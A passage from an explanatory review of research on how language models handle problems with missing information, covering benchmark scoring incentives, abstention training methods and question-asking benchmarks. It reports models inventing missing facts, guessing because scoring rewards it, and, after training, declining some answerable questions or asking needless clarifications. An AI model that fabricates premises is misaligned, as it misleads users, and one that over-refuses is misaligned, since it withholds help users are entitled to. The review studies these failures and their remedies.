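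Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each stopping point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and 81% to 99% of the failed attempts contained a correct explanation. That test is generous because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A better test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most of the models. The relevant information was therefore present inside the model, although a probe can also pick up stray traces of how the problems were edited, and its success does not prove that the model uses the same information.

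The team then used the probe to interrupt the model's reasoning. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the program inserted a note forbidding unstated assumptions and ended the reasoning there. With no further training, one 7-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 21% to 74% on 284 verified unanswerable problems, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 70% to 67%. When the program ended the reasoning without the note, fewer attempts ran out of tokens, but Qwen3-8B's share of invented answers rose from 17% to 30%. A model forced to stop reasoning in this way tends to give a number unless the prompt presents abstention as acceptable.

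### When a guess costs nothing

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a little algebra to argue that this scoring helps explain why models guess.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

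p − L(1 − p)

With no penalty, L is 0 and the expected score is just p. Any chance of being right, however small, then beats the certain zero for abstaining. With a penalty, answering is worthwhile only if p − L(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L)

A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t can solve L/(1 + L) = t for the penalty L, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The table shows how this penalty affects a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

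| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

The argument is about uncertainty in general, and a missing premise is a special case. If Anna's problem omits the price of a tyre, no numerical answer is correct, so a grader who gives points only for correct answers gives zero to both a guess and "I don't know". That tie alone wouldn't teach a model to guess, but a model is seldom certain that a problem has no answer, and the guess that fills a gap is often the one a benchmark expects. The expected answer to the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips is 72, which assumes that each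 friend bought one clip. A model that replied "72 times the number of clips each friend bought" would lose the point.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deduct marks for errors, and JEE candidates are told this in the instructions. The American SAT once deducted marks for errors too.

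The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. With a penalty of 0.05 points per error, o4-mini would score 20.3 and GPT-5-thinking-mini 20.7. With a penalty of 1 point, they would score −51 and −4.

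Benchmark incentives reach a model through the people who build it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores whenever they choose data, architectures and training methods, and that a change which makes a model abstain more will look like a step backwards. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from such choices.

They tested what happens when a model knows the scoring rule by putting 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stating the reward for abstaining in each prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The models evidently overestimated their chances of being right, and stating the rules cannot correct that.

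The same experiment tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, it cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the grader applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining never raises the score, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

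Testers can also penalise errors without telling the system being tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It applies a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The systems receive only the question, so the scores reflect how cautious each product is by default rather than how well it follows scoring instructions.

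### Training on problems that always have an answer

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to answer-only reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt only if its final answer is correct. Training therefore applies the same scoring rule as a test with no penalty for wrong answers, over many thousands of attempts. Usually every training problem also has an answer, so the model is never trained on a case where abstaining would have been rewarded more than answering.

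In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before and after training, they counted how often each model gave that reply on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 from UMWP, 1,032 factual ones such as "where are all aliens located?", and 246 from SUM, their own collection.

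Abstention fell in every model after training, by more than 80% in the worst cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. The models were not good at abstaining even before training, so these large percentage drops started from low rates.

In a second run, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit the competition problems, for example by deleting a key fact or making it vague. The table compares the two kinds of training.

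| Model | Abstained on UMWP, ordinary training | Abstained on UMWP, with 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary → with 10% | AMC 2023 accuracy, ordinary → with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

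After training, three of the four models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on about four in five of the unanswerable problems. The researchers describe the loss in accuracy as minimal, which is fair for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which three models lost nothing. It is less fair for the 40 problems of the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), on which the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 percentage points. A larger share of unanswerable problems in the training set reduces accuracy more. When they made up half of the set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The small mathematics model learned to abstain only when the share reached 30%.

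These models abstained far more on unanswerable problems and still solved most of the answerable ones, so in mathematics they must have learned to tell the two apart to some extent. The evidence that this skill carries over to other subjects is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, but all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than mathematics would have done equally well.

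The measurements are also somewhat rough. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% to be truly unanswerable, with only moderate agreement between them. Liu and colleagues drew their 1,000 problems from the same collection, so a few of the answers they counted as inventions may have been legitimate. An automatic check also gave credit only for the exact words "I don't know." as the final answer, so a reply that explained what was missing in other words, or gave a formula, counted as a failure.

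### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to put the penalty for overconfidence into the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this by asking a model to state its confidence p along with its answer. The reward is

v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, measures how far the stated confidence was from what happened. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it claims 90% confidence, it loses 0.57 points on average. If it claims 30%, it loses 0.21, which is the lowest loss available. Honest confidence therefore earns the most.

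This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. They point out that taking away t/(1 − t) for an error is equivalent to giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Imagine that a model's stated confidence decides whether its answer goes out, so that users with thresholds below p receive the answer and the others receive "I don't know". Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

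vp + (1 − p²)/2 = ½ + ½[v − (p − v)²]

The first term comes from the thresholds at which the model answers and the second from those at which it abstains. The result is the reward above, apart from constants. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its rewards by this kind of averaging. A single trained model can then be used at every threshold, because the program compares p with t after the model has replied.

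Users can't tell from a low confidence score why a model is unsure. A model might report 5% because a proof is too hard for it or because the problem omits the price of a tyre, and the user could help only in the second case. The methods below train models specifically to handle missing information.

### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model first writes a short judgement in which it reviews the given information, checks whether anything is missing, and concludes either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it concludes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

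The researchers first showed the models 1,091 examples of this format, which another language model had written. They then used reinforcement learning on the incomplete and complete problems that Fan and colleagues had published. The reward for each reply is the sum of four terms:

- Format: a reward for laying out the judgement correctly and stopping or continuing as it requires.
- Consistency: 1 if the final reply matches the judgement, so that a model which writes "unanswerable" and then gives a number earns nothing here.
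- Task: 1 for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete problem.
- Length: a small adjustment of at most 0.1, applied only to failures. It favours shorter replies when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed to solve a complete problem.

The task term does not penalise wrong answers. It gives a point for abstaining on unanswerable problems and, to discourage overuse, subtracts a point for abstaining on answerable ones. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is answerable at a, and is sure to solve it if it is. Answering earns a on average, while abstaining earns (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a, so abstaining is better only if a is below one third. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, which has no penalty for unnecessary abstention, the threshold is one half.

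The researchers tested the models on incomplete questions from Fan and colleagues' collection and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including one on medical diagnosis. They compared Judge-Then-Solve with the plain reinforcement learning described earlier, which used only the task term.

| Model and training | Detected | Abstained | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 |
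| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, plain | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 |
| R1-trained 14B model, before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 |
| R1-trained 14B model, plain | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 |
| R1-trained 14B model, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, models abstained almost as often as they noticed that information was missing. This is partly by design, because the method has the model give a formal verdict on whether information is missing and rewards it for following that verdict. The gain in detection is more informative, but it varied by model. The 14-billion-parameter model noticed missing information much more often than it had with plain training, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking improved very little and still missed over a quarter of the cases.

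The models also became too cautious. Before training, both attempted every complete question. Afterwards they declined 5% to 8% of them, and their accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and from 91.8% to 86.8% for the smaller model. Gu and colleagues consider this acceptable where an unsupported answer does more harm than a needless refusal, as in medicine, but it may not be acceptable for someone who wants help with homework.

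### Ask-Condition-Abstain

Judge-Then-Solve treats all abstention as equally good. Tong and colleagues want a model to be as useful as it can be without the missing fact, so their method, Ask-Condition-Abstain, gives a different reward to each of the five kinds of reply distinguished in their benchmark, MPB. The examples here are replies to the version of Anna's problem that lacks the price.

| Behaviour | Example | Reward |
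|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "How much does one tyre cost?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "She pays 12 times the price of a tyre." | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information to say." | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming a tyre costs 50, she pays 600." | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "She pays 600." | −1.0 |

The order reflects the researchers' preferences and is debatable. For example, a user who is about to leave may prefer a formula to a question. The large gap between the last two behaviours seems right, since a user can check a stated assumption and discard it.

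The researchers trained three open models on competition problems, about 30% of which they had made incomplete with the method that produced MPB. They compared the results with those from answer-only training and from training that rewards only "I don't know" on incomplete problems. The scores for Qwen3-8B follow, with MPB scored from 0 to 100.

| Qwen3-8B | MPB score | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
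|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% | 37.08% |
| Answer-only training | 8.66 | 93.85% | 64.58% |
| "I don't know" training | 48.72 | 88.02% | 63.33% |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | 51.73 | 91.50% | 64.16% |

Answer-only training made the model much better at mathematics but much worse at handling problems with missing premises, which fits the hallucination tax. Ask-Condition-Abstain more than reversed that decline, though it lowered the model's score by 2.35 percentage points on GSM8K and hardly at all on the AIME, a harder American competition.

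The comparison with "I don't know" training is less impressive. A model that always abstained would score 50 on MPB, so a score of 51.73 does not mean the model usually asks good questions. Tong and colleagues found that abstention appeared early in training, while asking and conditional answers increased more slowly. They also acknowledge that the margin over "I don't know" training should be interpreted in light of the fact that the reward and the benchmark use the same five categories. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better, with 57.20 against 49.43.

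The share of incomplete training problems also matters. In a smaller experiment, raising it from 10% to 30% to 50% increased MPB scores from 28.28 to 43.79 to 53.19 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.49% to 90.14% to 82.10%. The kind of incomplete problem mattered as well. Training on problems in the style of TreeCut gave an MPB score of only 15.41, presumably because the model learned to spot only one kind of gap.

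### Pause or Fabricate

The methods so far end when the model abstains or asks. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate*, let the exchange continue. They removed a sentence containing a number from each of a set of word problems, kept the sentence, and trained models by having them converse with a program that plays the user. The exchange has two stages and at most four turns:

1. The model either attempts the problem or replies "insufficient information". If it attempts an incomplete problem, the program tells it that it is wrong and it earns nothing for that turn.
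2. Once the model reports the gap, the program supplies the missing sentence, and the model solves the completed problem.

The reward for reporting missing information halves with each turn the model has already used, which encourages the model to report it immediately. A correct final answer earns another reward with more than twice the weight. Half of the training problems are complete, and the model loses points if it reports missing information in these.

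The models had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B reported the gap in 4.6% of incomplete GSM8K problems and went on to solve 1.8%. After training, it reported the gap in 90.8% and went on to solve 61.6%. In a mixed test of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of its reports of a gap were correct, which implies that it wrongly reported a gap in about 3.5% of the complete ones. The models also wrote less after first expressing doubt. On the SVAMP problems with swapped questions, the share of the text that came after that point fell from 63% to 27%.

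Accuracy on complete problems rose, with Qwen2.5-3B going from 77.1% to 83.7% on GSM8K. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps makes a model more careful, but a simpler explanation is that half of the training was rewarded practice on complete mathematics problems. These small models had more room to improve than the models in the other studies.

The program is also more helpful than most users. It provides the missing fact as soon as the model writes "insufficient information", so the model never has to work out what to ask for. It also reports when a premature attempt has failed, which is a strong hint that something is missing. A perfect exchange takes two turns, and the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2.9, so it often needed more than one try.

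### Ability and incentive

Two of these studies compared training against a prompt that only warned the model that information might be missing, because a warning would not teach a model to find gaps if it lacked that ability.

| Model | Measure | No warning | Warning in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Abstained | 21.1% | 65.8% | 72.4% |
| R1-trained 14B model | Abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 88.5% |
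| Qwen2.5-3B | Reported the gap | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reported the gap | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% |

The first two rows come from Gu and colleagues and the others from Qiu and colleagues. In all four models, the warning produced roughly half or more of the improvement that training did. The models could already find many of the gaps, but they did not find them or did not act on them because they had not been told that a problem might be incomplete. This is even clearer in Tong and colleagues' results. Their answer-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 8.84 out of 100 on UMWP, so it nearly always invented a fact. With one added sentence inviting it to reply "I don't know", it abstained on 74% of the UMWP problems. Its supervised training on the team's own data, before any reinforcement learning, may have helped it do this.

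Incentives do not explain every failure, however, and some look like limits of ability. On MPB, whose gaps are subtler, Qwen3-8B scored only 9.58 when prompted to express its uncertainty. Even after training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking missed 27% of the gaps in Gu and colleagues' tests. Abstaining is also easier than identifying the reason to abstain. With Liu and colleagues' alarm, Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the unanswerable problems but gave the correct reason on only 69%, so roughly one in nine of its abstentions came with a wrong reason.

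These teams trained only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Larger models may need less training to abstain well. They may also have received similar training already, which is hard to check because vendors seldom publish what they reward. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so part of the difference between methods could be due to chance.

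Language models did much of the scoring as well. In Judge-Then-Solve, language models decided whether a reply counted as abstention, both in training and in the tests. GPT-5 judged the replies on MPB. Human experts agreed with nearly all the verdicts they checked, so gross errors are unlikely, but a model trained with one judge may learn phrases that score well with that judge in particular. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for an exact match, but that check misses abstentions that are worded differently.

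Vendors have begun to change how often their models abstain. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini, released a few months earlier, declined almost none. But SimpleQA tests recall, so the missing information is something the model doesn't know rather than something the question leaves out. On MPB, where the questions themselves are incomplete, GPT-5 scored less than half as high as Tong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did after training for the task.

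## Working out what to ask for

A solver who notices that a problem is incomplete still has to work out what to ask. This is easy when Anna's tyre problem lacks only the price. Suppose instead that the problem says only that she replaces all four tyres on some cars, and asks what she pays. If n is the number of cars and p is the price of a tyre, the bill is 4np. Learning that a tyre costs 50 gives a bill of 200n, which could be 200, 400, 600 or more. Learning instead that there are 3 cars gives 12p, which could be almost any sum. The solver needs both facts to reduce the answer set to {600}.

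A sufficient set is a set of unknown facts whose values, whatever they are, would determine a single answer. The price and the number of cars form a sufficient set for this problem. The degree of missing information, k, is the size of the smallest sufficient set. Here k is 2. It was 1 when only the price was missing, and it is 0 for a complete problem. There can be more than one smallest set, since the number of tyres could replace the number of cars. Irrelevant unknowns, such as the make of the cars, do not count towards k.

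A solver can find such a set by working backwards from the question. The bill depends on the price and the number of tyres, and the number of tyres depends on the number of cars. This takes much of the reasoning needed to solve the problem, but without the numbers. It takes a step or two here, but in a problem with dozens of facts and rules, there can be several possibilities to follow at every step.

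The value of k describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a longer version of their animal puzzle, in which the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To be sure of telling all four apart, a player needs to know whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so k is 3. The player can identify the shark from the answer about gills alone, but needs all three answers to identify the turtle.

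### One missing fact

In QuestBench, Li and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which one more fact is enough. The model picks its question from a list, so a program can mark the choice right or wrong. The problems come from four domains:

- Logic: given rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and a few facts about Alice, the model must find which further fact would settle whether she has some other property.
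- Planning: a robot must rearrange blocks in as few moves as possible, but the model knows only part of the starting arrangement. Sometimes the best plan is the same in every possible case, and the right choice is "No questions needed".
- Grade-school mathematics in words, with one necessary value removed.
- The same kind of mathematics written as equations.

The researchers ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025. The table shows how often three of the models chose a correct question when given no examples, along with the results of a simple search program.

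| | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| Search program, up to 10 steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The models had nearly mastered the mathematics, but the best of them chose correctly in only 40% to 50% of the logic and planning problems. The mathematics problems are smaller, averaging three or four variables, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Models may also have had more training on school mathematics.

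To test whether the models chose the wrong questions because they could not solve the underlying problems, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. This raised Gemini's planning score from 47.3% to 53.8% and GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 33.4%, but changed neither model's logic score. The logic check was lenient because the completed problems have yes-or-no answers and a model needed to get only one of several completed versions right. Gemma 2 2B, a small model that picked the right logic question 0.1% of the time, passed on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems.

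How well the models noticed that information was missing was also only weakly related to how well they identified what was missing. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was about 0.1 in logic and planning and under 0.3 in mathematics. In planning, the models rarely noticed that anything was missing. On a set of problems of which 42% were incomplete, GPT-4o answered "not sure" to 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%.

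### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, extends the idea to problems that are missing up to four facts. Its 5,251 problems cover logic puzzles, grade-school equations, networks of genes that switch one another on and off, medical decision trees and the game of Twenty Questions. The model asks one question per turn, receives the answer and decides whether to ask another.

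MT-InfoSeek tested Qwen3-30B on multiple-choice medical questions, giving it an incomplete description of the patient and no chance to ask anything. It was right 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the information. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that a model asked good questions. To keep lucky guesses from inflating the results, MT-InfoSeek also records final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model has collected leave only one possible answer.

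The suite measures separately whether a model can judge how many facts are missing, whether it can name them, and whether it gathers enough of them before answering. The main comparison covers GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, seven Qwen models and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers ran each gpt-oss model at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 14 configurations in total. They also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on part of the suite.

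The models judged only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems to be complete. The test included no complete problems, so this is weak evidence that they can detect missing information. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. Averaged over 17 configurations, they gave the right number in 81% of problems with one missing fact, 42% with two and 24% with three. GPT-5 got 93.5%, 50.0% and 25.5%. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

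Identifying the missing facts was harder still. When models could choose up to four facts and were not told how many were missing, none picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 22.0% to 34.5% on problems with two missing facts.

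The models could usually solve the problems once they had the necessary facts. Most of the open models were tested on the completed logic problems, and they answered between 80% and 100% correctly. At its higher effort setting, gpt-oss-120B solved 99% of the problems that originally lacked two facts when those facts were supplied. When told only that two facts were missing, it named the right two in 11.5% of these problems. This is better evidence than QuestBench's check provides that choosing what to ask is a separate difficulty from solving the problem, although the paper gives no such figures for GPT-5 or the Gemini models.

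### Knowing when to stop

Models can do much better in conversation, because they don't have to choose every question in advance. The table shows how four configurations did on logic problems with three missing facts. The models had up to ten turns, and the prompt stated that the initial facts were insufficient.

| Model | Had enough facts | Answered correctly | Kept asking after it had enough | Average number of questions |
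|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 90.3% | 95.3% | 81.5% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 23.3% | 3.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% of the puzzles correctly but had grounds for its answer in only 40.5%. The puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a model that knew the answer in 40.5% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would be right about 70% of the time, close to Gemini's actual score. The same calculation comes within about two percentage points of the actual score for each of the other three models. Final accuracy on this task therefore overstates how often Gemini had grounds for its answer.

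GPT-5 succeeded largely by asking many questions. On problems with two missing facts, it asked 3.9 questions on average and gathered enough facts 97.5% of the time, and in 78.5% of these conversations it kept asking after it had enough. Gemini 3 Flash was better at choosing a question in advance. When told that one fact was missing, it named that fact 78% of the time, compared with 58.5% for GPT-5. But it tended to stop too soon, asking 2.3 questions on average when two facts were missing. Planning good questions and continuing to ask until the answer is settled therefore seem to be different skills.

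In problems with at least two missing facts, when models asked an irrelevant question first and then a relevant one, they gathered enough facts almost as often as when they started with a relevant question. The gap was within five percentage points for 12 of the 14 configurations. The researchers also searched the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. Models that named more of the necessary facts there were more likely to gather enough of them, but general remarks that more information was needed did not predict whether they would.

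The results varied by domain. Most models solved the grade-school equations so reliably that the researchers had to write harder ones, and GPT-5-mini gathered every necessary fact in those as well. But gpt-oss-120B, at medium effort, often stopped asking too early on the original equations. When four quantities were missing, it asked for 2.4 on average and got the right answer 31.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough facts in about 90% of the gene problems with four missing facts, but in only 38% of the logic problems with three missing.

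### Asking in the right order

In the medical problems, an early answer can change what the doctor should ask next. A decision tree for pelvic pain, for example, starts with whether the pain is acute or chronic, and the answer determines which examination should follow. The model reached the right recommendation more often when it asked questions in the right order, even among conversations that covered all the same facts. The researchers did not assign the order at random, so some of this difference may be because those cases were easier. GPT-5 reached the right recommendation in 79.3% of cases with one missing fact and 69.6% of cases with four.

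To benefit from asking good questions, a model must also be able to use the answers. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed transcripts of Twenty Questions games and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models were better at this. The models were good at ruling out most candidates early in the game, but their later questions often failed to separate the few that remained.

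### Asking without being prompted

QuestBench gives the model a list of questions, and MT-InfoSeek gives it notice that facts are missing. Chatbot users usually provide neither. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models ask for missing facts unprompted. In one example, similar to Anna's errand, a user wants to know how many square tiles with 60-centimetre sides to buy for a living room 6 metres long. The room's width is missing, so any particular number is a guess.

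The CRITIC-math benchmark contains 1,311 incomplete problems that DeepSeek R1 made by editing competition problems. R1 also checked that they were incomplete, and people reviewed a sample. Some problems lack a premise, and others lack the question itself, such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." The five models were R1, Qwen3-plus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini, all from early 2025.

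Given only the problem, the models asked a question in about 25% of cases. When the prompt invited them to ask if they needed information, the rate rose to about 50%. Even with the invitation, they asked questions on at most 2.5% of the easier complete problems and 8.3% of the harder ones.

When the models did ask, their questions usually targeted the gap accurately. This suggests that choosing the question was not the main obstacle in these problems, although it was in the logic puzzles. The researchers could read the reasoning of R1 and Qwen3-plus. In about a fifth of the cases where these models failed to ask about a missing premise, they had already recognised the need to ask in their reasoning. In one case, the model concluded that it was best to request more details and drafted a question, but then replied with a final answer. When the question itself was missing, the models made one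 up in their reasoning more than 90% of the time.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

A model that does not ask may still get the missing facts later, because users often add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting 600 complete tasks, including GSM8K problems and programming tasks, into small pieces. In one GSM8K problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A program playing the user then reveals at most one further fact per message, whether or not the model asks for it.

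All 15 models, the newest from spring 2025, did worse on every task when the facts arrived gradually, with an average drop of 39%. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.2% to 64.3%. The scoring was generous, since the program checked every answer a model attempted and stopped as soon as one was correct. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

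The models tended to offer a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on that attempt after the user supplied the real facts. In a further test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still below the 93.0% it scored on the complete tasks.

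In MT-InfoSeek, by contrast, models often gathered more of the necessary facts when they could spread the same number of questions over several turns. The difference is probably that the models in MT-InfoSeek were asking the questions. A model that asks a question has not yet committed to an answer, and it can use each reply to choose the next question. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, the models usually answered first and learned the facts afterwards. If a model assumed a price of 50 and told Anna in its first reply that her bill came to 600, that 600 is part of the text it reads when she mentions that the tyres cost 80.

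### Training a model to ask

The simplest training method is to show a model examples of good behaviour. CRITIC-math did this by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,800 of R1's replies, which included both clarifying questions and correct solutions. The version trained on the replies without R1's reasoning asked for clarification on 78% of the problems with a missing premise, but also on 4.1% of the easier complete problems and 13.2% of the harder ones. It solved 73.4% of the easier complete problems, while the official reasoning model built from the same base solved 97.5%. Much of that difference probably reflects the official model's far more extensive training, so the gap does not show how much learning to ask reduces accuracy.

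Reinforcement learning can reward the questions themselves. Ask-Condition-Abstain gives its highest reward for asking, but the exchange ends there, so the reward doesn't depend on how useful the reply would have been. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure that usefulness directly. Their method, CIGAsk, takes a fixed copy of the model and compares the probability it gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

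gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the gain is zero. The copy stays fixed so that the measure doesn't shift as the model learns.

This reward teaches a model how to ask but not when, so the method adds a bonus at the end of each conversation:

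| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request needed clarifying | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request was clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose a model assigns probability b to a request needing clarification. The average bonus is 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) for asking and −0.3b for not asking, so the bonus alone favours asking whenever b is above one third.

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on requests about financial tables, some of them unclear, such as one that asks for a figure without saying which year. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87.3% of the unclear requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Since only about 16% of the requests in this collection are unclear, roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. The untrained model, prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, did so more often for clear requests (41.0%) than for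 unclear ones (32.9%).

### What a needless question costs

A needless question takes up the user's time and can also make the answer worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, the untrained model scored 0.312 when it answered every request directly and 0.177 when a prompt forced it to ask about every request. CIGAsk reached 0.795 despite its excess questions, but that score does not count the user's time. The user in these tests was another language model, GPT-4o, which knew what the request meant and always replied.

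Whether to ask depends on how likely the model's best assumption is to be right and how much trouble an error would cause. Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of trouble and a wrong answer causes 10. If the assumption is right with probability q, answering without asking causes 10(1 − q) units on average, so asking is better when q is below 0.9. In Anna's problem, q is close to 1 for the number of wheels and close to 0 for the price.

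MT-InfoSeek counts all questions equally. This suits puzzles about Alice, where it does no harm if GPT-5 asks two more questions than it needs about her character. But in the decision tree for pelvic pain, a model can ask for the result of a laparoscopy, which is an operation, so an unnecessary question could mean unnecessary surgery in practice.

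## What success and failure on these tests show

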